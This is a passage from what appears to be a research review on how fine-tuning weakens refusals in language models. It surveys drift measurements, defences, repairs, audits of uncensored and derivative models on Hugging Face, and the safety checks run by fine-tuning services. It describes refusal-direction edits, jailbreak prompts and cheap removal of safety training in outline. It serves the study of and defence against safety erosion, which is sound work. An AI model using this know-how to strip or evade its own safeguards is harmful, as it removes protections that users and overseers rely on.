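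Later work suggests the depth of safety training depends on the method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request before answering, and the divergence then spread over the whole assessment and peaked near the decision.

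The model also represents harm beyond the opening of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of responses. The longer the response was by that point, the better the hidden states at the marker separated harmful responses from harmless ones. The model can therefore represent its own text as harmful while continuing to write it. This is consistent with disconnection, although the evidence from hidden states is again only correlational. Other researchers have looked for safety behaviour concentrated in particular parts of the network instead of at particular positions in the response. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that trace this behaviour to 50 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), 5% of the neurons, or even one neuron.

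### Drift during training

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracks a model's weights throughout harmless training instead of only comparing them before and after. To get directions for measuring the weights' movement, the researchers first trained one copy of each model with DPO on 10,000 safety preference pairs and other copies with SFT on 3,000 unsafe answers. The resulting weight changes gave a safety direction and two danger directions. Moving the weights along a danger direction made the model less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it safer, so the directions causally affect behaviour.

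They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and calculated how far the weights had moved along each direction. Movement along the danger directions grew from 0 to about 6 while a reward model's safety score fell from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score kept falling, to below 1.0. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. Runs with Alpaca and with two Llama models gave similar patterns, and more data produced more movement. With 50,000 Alpaca examples instead of 3,000, the final movement rose from about 8 to 12 and the final safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

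This part of the study is correlational and lacks an important control. The danger directions came from SFT and the safety direction from DPO. Harmless SFT may move a model along the danger directions partly because all SFT on other people's text changes models in similar ways. A third direction, from SFT on safe answers, would show whether the drift has anything to do with danger.

The same directions give a risk score for a single training example $z$. If one step on $z$ changes weight matrix $m$ by $\Delta W_m$, the score is

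$$\text{risk}(z)=\sum_m\left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m}{\lVert\Delta W_m\rVert},\;\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle,$$

where $\hat V$ is a direction scaled to length 1. To test the score, the researchers ranked the examples, took five groups of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate model on each. The table shows harmful-compliance rates for Dolly, using the danger direction from BeaverTails.

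| Model | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The rate fell steadily from group to group in 10 of 12 such tests across both datasets and danger directions. Retraining shows that the highly ranked examples do more damage, but not that drift along the danger direction causes it. A reward model that rated the text of each example separated the highest and lowest groups nearly as well as the danger-direction ranking did, with an average gap of 43.8 points compared with 49.9. Some of the risk must therefore be visible in the text, although the reward model ordered the middle groups badly.

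Scores calculated with Qwen3-8B also ranked the damage correctly in Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 28.9% in the riskiest group to 2.0% in the safest. Emergent misalignment seems less consistent across models, since Paulo and colleagues found that different examples affected different models.

The size of an example's update predicted its risk poorly. When the researchers skipped the scaling by $\lVert\Delta W_m\rVert$, short answers dominated the top of the ranking, and the Dolly group ranked riskiest produced a rate of 13.1%, compared with 41.3% for the middle group. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that examples with the largest gradients do the most harm.

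### How much tuning contributes to one response

Tuning can also have less influence on some responses than on others while the weights stay the same. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure this by running the base model's layers alongside the tuned model's. If $x_l$ is the tuned model's hidden state before layer $l$, the next state is

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\underbrace{f_{\text{base}}(x_l,l)}_{\text{pretraining part}}+\underbrace{f_{\text{tuned}}(x_l,l)-f_{\text{base}}(x_l,l)}_{\text{tuning part}}.$$

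The split is exact for any model whose base version is available. Let $P$ and $T$ be the sums of the two parts over all layers, at the last token of the prompt. The tuning contribution is then

$$\text{TuCo}=\frac{\lVert T\rVert}{\lVert P\rVert+\lVert T\rVert}.$$

For example, if $P$ has size 8 and $T$ has size 2, TuCo is 0.2. Changes can cancel out in the sum. If the tuning part adds something in one layer and removes it in the next, the two changes contribute nothing to $T$.

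Nuti and colleagues made the fine-tuning component up to 25% larger or smaller while the model ran, and showed that it has a causal effect on behaviour. Changing its size altered how often models agreed with political and religious statements, and choosing the best size for each subject raised MMLU scores by 1 to 3% on average.

The evidence on safety is correlational. TuCo was lower on harmful prompts written to get around refusals, and lower still on those that succeeded. When a prompt the model refused was paired at random with one it answered harmfully, the refused prompt had the higher TuCo 87% of the time in Llama 2 13B and 66% of the time in Vicuna 13B. The prompts that succeeded also differed from the others in wording, which may account for some of the gap. The weights were the same for every prompt, so a model can fail to refuse without having lost any of its training. Nuti and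 colleagues did not study erosion, and TuCo would have to be modified to measure it, because after a second round of fine-tuning the tuning part would contain both the original training and whatever had weakened it.

### Refusal that returned without the edited weights

If fine-tuning restores a lost behaviour by reversing the change that removed it, the weights should return to their earlier values as well. Glass, Tucker and colleagues tested this on refusals in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026). They edited the weights of five assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters to suppress a direction in the hidden states associated with refusal, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which about one answer in a thousand is a refusal, and the rate rose to 61%.

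To see whether the edit had gone, they calculated

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{after}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the refusal direction and $W$ a weight matrix. A value of 0 means that the edit is intact and 1 that the weights act along $d$ as strongly as before. The average was 0.01, although 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour had disappeared. Fine-tuning did change the weights along $d$, nearly three times as much as along random directions, but the changes had little in common with the pattern that the edit had removed.

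The edit clearly caused the loss of refusals, and fine-tuning on OpenOrca caused their return, since the same training hardly changed the refusal rate of unedited models. How the refusals returned is unknown. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models learned to refuse in a way that bypasses the edit, but they did not test whether the recovered refusals still depend on the old direction. Reinforcement learning on other data left the refusal rate at 7%, so further training does not always restore refusals.

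This experiment began with a deliberate edit rather than with erosion, but it shows that a model's behaviour can return to an earlier state even when its weights do not. So if we find no sign of the weights moving back towards the base model, the model may still have returned to the base model's behaviour.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Several of these accounts assume that safety depends on a few identifiable directions, which a developer might protect during fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none that belonged to safety alone. They tested the strongest directions in the weight change from the base model to either the tuned model or a version trained only on safe answers.

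In the first test, models were fine-tuned on mathematics or on harmful answers, and only the part of the change that lay in the candidate directions was kept. These directions made both kinds of training slightly more effective than random ones did. In Llama-3.2-1B, harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping three quarters of the directions gave a score of 3.66 with the strongest ones and 3.56 with random ones. In a second test, where a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics, removing the candidate directions lowered both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy. Because both tests are interventions, they provide causal evidence that these particular directions serve learning in general.

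The other two tests compared subspaces, which is correlational. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the main directions of two weight changes, $k_1$ and $k_2$ in number, their overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

which is 0 for unrelated subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. The changes from mathematics and from harmful answers overlapped more with each other than either did with the original tuning. Hidden states for harmful prompts likewise shared their main directions with those for mathematics prompts, sometimes more than two sets of harmful prompts did with each other.

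These findings contradict each other less than they seem to. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the main directions of the weight change, in which the weights moved furthest, whereas Guo and colleagues looked for directions in which a small movement has a large effect on refusals. A similar distinction applies to hidden states. Suppose that the states for all prompts vary by 10 units along the same fifty directions, and that harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 units along another direction, in which each group hardly varies. The two groups then have the same main directions, but their position along that other direction separates them perfectly. The persona features that changed GPT-4o's behaviour are single directions of this kind. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt defences that protect the main directions of safety training, but they have not shown that harm and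 refusal lack directions of their own.

Another intervention suggests that the ability to produce harmful text is partly separate from a model's other abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights involved in producing harmful text and then fine-tuned the models on Dolly. Compared with unpruned models after the same training, the harmfulness score was 88% lower for Llama-3.1-8B, 59% lower for Qwen2.5-14B and 32% lower for Qwen2.5-32B. Both findings could be true, because the removed weights produce harmful answers rather than refusals. Refusal may share its weights with everything else a model has learned, while the ability to write harmful text may depend on a smaller set that developers can partly remove.

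## Experiments in preventing and repairing the loss

Preserving refusals by blocking a supposed cause of their loss is better evidence for that cause than measuring a model that has already changed. Several experiments have done this. Including a few hundred refusals in harmless fine-tuning kept nearly all of a model's refusals and only slightly reduced performance on the new task. Restricting how training may change the model's processing of harmful prompts did the same. Repairs after fine-tuning can raise refusal rates within seconds, but sometimes well above the original level, and it is often unclear how many safe requests the repaired model refuses.

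### Safety as an earlier task

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on a series of tasks without losing its ability on the earlier ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety as the earlier task. They trained the base model Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half answers to harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained it on 5,000 GSM8K problems, using ordinary SFT or one of six continual-learning methods. The methods that store safety examples kept 250 of them.

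| Method | What it does | What it needs | Harmful compliance | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | – | – | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Refresh Learning | Replays stored refusals, with a brief unlearning step before each update | Safety examples | 0.2% | 22.0% |
| DER | Reproduces the safety-trained model's token scores on stored prompts | Safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of each update that would make stored refusals less likely | Safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% |
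| LwF | Keeps the last hidden states on the new task's data close to their earlier values | Safety-trained model | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| MagMax | Merges the two stages, keeping the larger change to each weight | Base model | 16.0% | 22.8% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that refusals depend on | Sensitivities measured on safety data | 44.8% | 23.8% |

A-GEM gives the clearest test of interference through shared weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the task loss and $s$ the gradient of the loss on stored refusals, it replaces $g$ with

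$$g - \frac{g\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s \qquad\text{whenever } g\cdot s<0.$$

For example, if $g=(3,-1)$ and $s=(0,1)$, the new gradient is $(3,0)$. The model still learns from the task, but a small step no longer raises the loss on the stored refusals. Removing this component lowered harmful compliance from 66.0% to 0.9%, so most of the weakening of refusals came from interference that wasn't needed to learn the mathematics task. The result fits the trade-off theory, since mathematics problems and safety prompts hardly overlap.

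EWC's failure is also informative because the method resembles a defence based on the curvature theory. It may have failed because it measures sensitivity while the model is still confident, when the curvature for refusals is low. The penalty may therefore be weakest for the refusals the model has learned best. It was still strong enough to obstruct other learning, cutting the score in a separate programming run from 20.7% to 8.5%.

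Most of the differences in mathematics scores are small for a test of 500 problems, but some methods lowered scores more on other tasks. Refresh Learning, for example, reduced accuracy at classifying film reviews by 8.1 points. The increase in refusals of safe requests was clearer. When Alssum and colleagues trained models on data that were one tenth harmful, those trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of safe requests that sound alarming, compared with about 1% after ordinary SFT and 1% to 3% with LwF. A possible explanation, from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), is that training a model to refuse harmful requests also teaches it to react to harmless words in those requests. DER's memory held only unsafe prompts, so adding harmless prompts that resemble them might reduce these refusals.

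When the data included harmful examples, A-GEM's harmful-compliance rate rose to between 7% and 17%, while DER's stayed below 6%. LwF's rates were suspiciously identical to those on clean data for all three tasks, but its rate on mathematics jumped to 55.6% when a fifth of the data were harmful. DER still worked with only 50 stored examples, with a rate of 3.5%. So few examples can't noticeably change the ratio of pretraining to alignment data, which is the quantity that matters in the theory of elasticity.

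DER's advantage over existing defences was small. SafeInstr, which simply mixes refusals into the task data, gave 5.8% on mathematics, compared with DER's 2.3%. Lisa, which alternates between task and safety data, did slightly better than DER on two of the three tasks. Alssum and colleagues used the same training settings throughout and report no tuning of the rival methods. Their safety-trained model was also much simpler than a commercial assistant, and outsiders usually don't have a commercial assistant's original safety data.

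### Constraints on weights and activations

A developer can also try to preserve the model's internal response to harmful prompts. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, combine two constraints in a method called CWAC. They collect the inputs $X$ that one matrix in each protected layer receives when the original assistant refuses harmful prompts. They then find directions in which those inputs hardly vary and use a projection $\Pi$ to confine each weight change $\Delta W$ to them. Since $\Pi X\approx 0$,

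$$(W+\Delta W\,\Pi)X\approx WX,$$

and the matrix gives nearly the same output on those prompts as before. The other constraint penalises changes to 100 features associated with refusal, which the team found with a sparse autoencoder.

The team fully fine-tuned four assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters on film reviews, news classification and mathematics, using 5,000 harmless examples for each. The table shows the average share of unsafe replies when the team tested each constraint separately.

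| Model | Ordinary SFT | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.3% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

Either constraint prevented much of the damage, which supports the view that refusals disappear because training changes how the model processes harmful prompts. *RefusalGuard* (2026) similarly reports that mathematics training did less damage when the method preserved the internal structure associated with refusal. Both results are compatible with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that the main directions of safety training are not specific to safety, because CWAC chooses its directions from the model's inputs on harmful prompts instead.

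The case for combining the weight and activation constraints is weaker. Constraining only the weights worked better for Mistral. For Llama-2, combining them gained less than two points over constraining only the weights, because the three weight-only results average 14.5%, not the 17.8% printed in the paper. On a given prompt, a layer's activations can change only if weights somewhere in the model have changed, which contradicts the theoretical argument that activations can drift even when the weights stay fixed. The activation penalty probably helps because the weight constraint covers only one kind of matrix, so the others can still change.

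With CWAC, average task accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary SFT in the main comparison. Preparing the autoencoder took 6.5 hours, and training then took less than 10% longer than ordinary SFT. The model may have become too cautious, but the team did not test whether it refused safe requests. CWAC needs the original assistant and a set of harmful prompts, but not the base model or the developer's safety data.

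The comparison with other defences is difficult to trust. The team does not report tuning them, and the results for one, AsFT, vary widely between experiments. Llama-3 trained with AsFT solved 40.4% of the mathematics problems in the main comparison and 60.2% in the experiment on separate constraints. This 20-point difference is larger than many of the differences between methods.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a constraint on the model's outputs. They argue that limiting the average loss on safety examples can hide serious failures. If 5 refusals in 100 worsen by 2 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.1. Their method is meant to limit the share of examples whose loss rises by more than a threshold. Because a share changes in jumps, they replace it with a smoother quantity. With their main settings, each example contributes

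$$\max\big(1+10(\Delta-0.1),\,0\big)=\max(10\,\Delta,\,0),$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in its loss. Keeping the average of this below 0.05 means keeping the average rise below 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. In practice, the method therefore still limits an average, though a very strict one in which gains on some examples can't offset losses on others. It requires 5,000 safety examples.

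### Refusing after harmful training

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* tests a defence called SafeHold on training data that consist entirely of harmful examples. The company running the fine-tuning adds two terms to the training loss, both calculated on eight harmful prompts that it supplies. One term keeps the probabilities of the first response token close to the original assistant's, and the other trains the model to write a complete refusal. The method needs the original assistant, but not the base model or a large safety dataset.

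The researchers tested five models on requests for malicious code. The original models complied with 52.0% of these requests on average, and models trained on the harmful data without a defence complied with 95.1%. The next table shows the effect of each part of the defence.

| Added to the training loss | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 71.9% |
| First-token probabilities and the first word of a refusal | 61.7% |
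| Complete refusal | 43.3% |
| First-token probabilities and complete refusal | 23.1% |

These results suggest that safety depends only partly on the first few tokens. Protecting the opening helped, but much less than also training the rest of the refusal. In a separate test of one undefended model, 22 of the 32 responses with the highest initial probability of refusal began by refusing and then gave harmful content. The full method also left models safer than they were originally, so it adds safety training as well as preserving their existing safety.

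SafeHold seems to have few side effects, but the evidence is odd. Its models refused 2.7% of safe requests, compared with 4.3% for the originals. The undefended models refused 59%, even though they complied with nearly every harmful request, which casts some doubt on this measurement. Scores on a programming test rose from 42.0% for the originals to 48.4% with SafeHold, though nothing in the training data would obviously teach ordinary programming. Because all the user's examples were harmful, the experiment doesn't show how well a model can learn a legitimate task under this defence.

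### Sensitivity to settings

The researchers compared three weights for SafeHold's complete-refusal term on the same tests they used to report its results. Averaged over all the models and tests, harmful compliance was 23.1% with the chosen weight, 48.5% with half of it and 37.6% with twice as much. The best rival defence, Lisa, scored 47.4%, so SafeHold would have lost its lead with half the chosen weight. The researchers implemented the rivals from their published descriptions and don't report a similar search for their settings.

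As Fraser and colleagues point out, most experiments on fine-tuning and safety use a single run with fixed settings, which makes studies hard to compare. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated their comparison of seven rival defences with three random seeds, but where they could, they copied the rivals' settings from the original papers, and those settings may not suit a different experiment. *AsFT* (2025) found that SafeInstr and another method that relies on safety data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates.

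*TamperBench* (2026) searched systematically for good settings for the defences, but both the default and the tuned versions largely failed against strong harmful fine-tuning. This result provides little evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data, for which simpler measures may be enough, such as leaving out examples with large gradients or replaying the model's own answers.

### Repair after fine-tuning

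SafeTune is a software library that tests many defences and repairs with the same procedure (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*). To create models that need repair, the team fine-tuned four assistants for one epoch on up to five kinds of harmless data. The table shows the percentage-point change in average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests.

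| Model | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The same code data removed most of one model's refusals and almost none of another's.

The team then compared three approaches. A weight patch takes the weight changes from training a copy of the original assistant to be safer and adds them to the fine-tuned model. Constrained retraining starts again from the original assistant and repeats the fine-tuning with a safeguard. Unlearning trains the fine-tuned model against harmful answers while preserving other behaviour. The next table shows refusal rates for the best method of each kind.

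| Model and data | Original | After fine-tuning | Weight patch | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Nine of the 12 results exceed the original refusal rate, so "repair" is slightly misleading. Seth and colleagues measured refusals of safe requests separately but give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the increase is useful caution. In Guo and colleagues' account of lost refusals, the old safety mechanism survives. A successful patch doesn't show this, because a patch made from new safety training could work without the old mechanism.

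The methods varied widely in their effect on task performance. On mathematics, the constrained retraining in the table scored 8.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, while an unlearning-based patch called SCRUB reduced the score to zero. Several other defences, including Lisa and AsFT, hardly improved on ordinary fine-tuning, although Lisa had done well in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues. The library checks its implementations against the original descriptions, but this doesn't ensure that each one is tuned for a new model. Each result also comes from a single run.

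The strength of a safety patch also matters, because a stronger one can make a model less safe. After Llama-3.2-3B had trained on 8,000 medical consultations, its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A patch that treated each layer separately raised the refusal rate to 72.0% in about four seconds, and medical accuracy rose slightly, from 50.6% to 53.1%. But a simpler patch at full strength reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

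A general refusal test can also miss the failure that matters to a particular company. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. But on prompts about unfair lending, the share of replies that justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Patching the model's weights and adjusting its activity as it writes lowered this share to 83.3%, still above the original level, and raised refusals of these prompts from 0% back to the original 8.3%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had 24 prompts and that the repair restored only two refusals.

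The library includes a guide to choosing a method, based mainly on what a developer has access to. A weight patch needs the original assistant and a safer version of it. Seth and colleagues made the safer version with public preference data, so the patch requires neither the developer's original safety data nor a base model in the sense used here. Constrained retraining needs the original assistant and the fine-tuning data, and unlearning needs examples of what to forget and what to keep. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that they based the guide entirely on damage they caused themselves, using one training recipe. They don't know whether it would work for a model that someone else had fine-tuned in an unknown way.

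## Evidence from released models and fine-tuning services

Among the few published derivatives (fine-tuned versions of a released model) that researchers have tested, some refuse harmful requests less often than the original assistant and others refuse more often. Researchers often don't know what data the makers used, so they can't tell whether conflicting responses caused a change. The results suggest that a safety test of the original model doesn't reliably predict how safe any one derivative will be. OpenAI and Microsoft test the models that their customers fine-tune, but only for certain kinds of harm.

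### Choosing models from Hugging Face

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested derivative models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish model weights. They mainly wanted to try out a repair method, but they first measured how far each derivative had moved from its original.

They collected 2,688 derivatives of the four most often fine-tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. A keyword search for terms about fine-tuning and safety left 1,298 descriptions. They then used a language model to check whether each description stated the task, the method, the training data and any safety measures. Only 362 named the training data, and only 65 covered all four points.

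The researchers picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented derivatives and kept two families. The nine Llama-3.2-1B models are Meta's assistant, the untuned base model and seven derivatives. The five Qwen3-1.7B models are the original assistant and four derivatives.

Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their sample is not random and favours well-documented models. They also included some deliberately unsafe models. Their averages therefore describe these derivatives, not models on Hugging Face as a whole. The direction of the bias is unclear, since makers who document their work may also be more careful about safety.

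### Changes in refusals

The safety score in this study is 100 minus the average rate of harmful compliance across five sets of requests. The researchers also measured how many safe but alarming-sounding requests each model answered. The table shows the change from the original assistant in points, so a negative number in either column means the model got worse.

| Type | Family | Purpose of the derivative | Safety score | Safe requests answered |
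|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Llama | Calling other programs (APIGen) | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Ordinary task | Llama | Calling other programs (Instruct-v2) | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Ordinary task | Llama | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Ordinary task | Llama | General instructions with reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary task | Llama | Programming | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Ordinary task | Qwen | Programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
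| Ordinary task | Qwen | Calling other programs | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| Safety | Llama | Safe conversation (Aegis) | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Safety | Qwen | Checking text against rules (DynaGuard) | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Altered on purpose | Llama | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Altered on purpose | Qwen | "Harmful" fine-tuning | −2.7 | −18.6 |

Among the seven derivatives for ordinary tasks, five became less safe and two became safer. The average change was almost zero, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. In the laboratory experiments with *SafeTune*, by contrast, 15 of 16 models fine-tuned on harmless data refused less than their originals.

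The Qwen model for calling other programs also answered far fewer safe requests, so its safety score probably rose because it had become more inclined to refuse in general. The Qwen programming model got worse on both measures, and its score on knowledge and reasoning fell by 16.9 points, so its lower safety score may be part of a general decline.

Han and Takahashi report that, on average, safety fell by 4.9 points for Llama and rose slightly for Qwen. The Llama average includes the untuned base model, which scored 17.5 points below the assistant but had no instruction tuning to lose. Without the base model, the average fall is 3.1 points.

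Two of the Llama derivatives, Aegis and the programming model, were probably made from the base model and so never had Meta's instruction tuning either. The researchers compared one weight matrix in each derivative with the assistant's. The difference was 18.3% for these two, the same as for the untuned base model, but no more than 3.8% for the other derivatives. If the two did start from the base model, fine-tuning made them safer, since Aegis scored 3.3 points above the base model and the programming model 14.4 points above it. Among the four remaining Llama derivatives for ordinary tasks, the average fall is only 0.6 points.

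### Models altered on purpose

Results were mixed even for models whose makers wanted them to refuse less, where the effect should be clearest. The Llama model without refusals lost only 1.9 points. Among larger models, Han and Takahashi tested four derivatives each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. A Qwen model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost 6.4 points, while an "uncensored" Llama model gained 3.8. A Llama model for programming puzzles lost 13.3 points, more than any of the deliberately altered models.

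Either some of the alterations failed or the test could not detect them. The test may have missed some because the researchers gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. This makes the comparison consistent, but it could restore refusals that users would not see without that prompt. The gap between the Llama assistant and its base model was also only 17.5 points, which left little room for a fall.

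The scoring is a more serious problem. Three language models judged each reply, and the majority verdict was used. On about 276,000 replies from repaired models, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected from three coin tosses. In one case, the majority counted a string of punctuation marks and numbers as compliance with a harmful request. In another, it did the same for a reply from DynaGuard that called the request a clear violation. The judges also marked some replies that began with a refusal as harmful, although those replies may have gone on to comply.

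Random errors make real differences look smaller. If the judges were wrong about 30% of each model's replies, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4. Systematic errors could distort the results in either direction. Changes of two or three points in the table are therefore weak evidence, and even the larger ones are uncertain. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the changes only as a guide to their direction.

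They also tried a quicker check than testing each model's replies, comparing the hidden-state direction associated with refusal in each derivative with the same direction in its original. The similarity predicted the overall decline poorly. For example, the two directions were almost identical for the Qwen programming model (a cosine similarity of 0.97), even though its safety score had fallen by 13.5 points.

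### Unknown training data

We can't attribute a fall in refusals to conflicting responses without knowing what responses the model trained on and how they differed from what the original model would have written. Model descriptions rarely give enough detail to establish this. We can't infer much from the task either, since the three derivatives for calling other programs changed by −5.7, −1.1 and +18.5 points. These models also differed in their data and training methods, and nobody trained a matching control on other data.

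Two models described as products of "harmful" fine-tuning show that the label can be misleading. One was made from Qwen3-1.7B and the other from Llama-3.1-8B, both with a dataset of the same name. For both models, the share of safe requests answered was 19 to 20 points lower than for the original, while one safety score rose by about 3 points and the other fell by about 3. This would make sense if the dataset paired harmful requests with refusals, because most of it would then agree with the earlier safety training. We can't tell from the name alone whether it did.

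Model size is another limitation. Most of the derivatives had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and the original Llama assistant scored only 16.9 out of 100 on knowledge and reasoning in this study. Such a model may give a harmless answer to a harmful request because it can't do what the user asked. The eight larger derivatives are too few and too varied to show how the effect changes with size.

### Other audits

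Larger studies address somewhat different questions. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports tests of 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. It concludes that training after pretraining, and distillation (training on another model's output), may systematically weaken safety. But comparing finished models can't isolate the cause, because their developers also made many other choices. The three safest models had all gone through extensive training after pretraining, so any such effect is avoidable.

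*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) makes a closer comparison by pairing 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. The medical models broke safety rules 3.4 percentage points less often on average, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.45). Only seven of the 14 did better than their counterparts. Within the MedGemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than its counterpart and the 27-billion-parameter model did better.

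Models deliberately altered to be less safe are common enough to distort an audit that doesn't separate them from ordinary ones. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. The count covers only deliberate changes, so it is not evidence about models that became less safe by accident. 10a Labs also did not test how the models behaved.

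### Why a test of the original model is not enough

A safety evaluation tests one set of weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the result does not carry over to derivatives, because others can fine-tune the model, merge it with another, compress it or connect it to tools without the developer's knowledge. No mechanism ensures that anyone tests the new version before people use it, and each later modification can make it differ more from the model that passed.

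Most of the evidence that Toh and Jain cite concerns people who deliberately strip out safety training, some for a few hundred dollars. This proves that a safe original can have an unsafe derivative, but not that a typical derivative is unsafe. The published models for ordinary tasks support a more modest version of the argument. Their safety scores changed very little on average, but individual scores changed by anything from −13.5 to +18.5 points, and a company uses one particular model. Even allowing for poor scoring, a company would be unwise to assume that a given derivative behaves like its original.

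Testing the derivative is therefore necessary, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed that a single benchmark may not be enough. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating both the training and the testing, and note that this costs money and harms the environment. A company that downloads a finished model can repeat only the tests. *SafeTune* describes the person who did the fine-tuning as best placed to measure and repair the damage, because that person has the original model and the data.

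### Checks by companies that sell fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without access to its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains and runs the model. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (January 2024) warned that such services made closed models almost as risky as open ones. Researchers behind the first experiments with harmless data wrote the brief. They had also found that screening the training examples was not enough, because examples that moderation tools did not flag could still weaken a model's refusals. They advised policymakers to focus on how people use fine-tuned models rather than on whether the weights are public.

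According to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI now tests each model after fine-tuning in 13 categories, which include threats, hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. If too many of the model's replies fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. The company also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

Microsoft checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. It first scans the training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. Customers can't change the limits or deploy a model that exceeds them. This description dates from November 2025 and covers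 GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

The scan before training can catch openly harmful examples, but it would probably let through the lists, mathematics problems and short answers that weakened refusals in laboratory experiments. Only a test of the trained model could detect that damage. Both companies apply fixed limits rather than comparing the trained model with the original, so a model could refuse less often than the original and still pass. Their categories also leave out other kinds of erosion, so a model could pass even if it no longer kept to a requested format or had become more deceptive without producing prohibited content.

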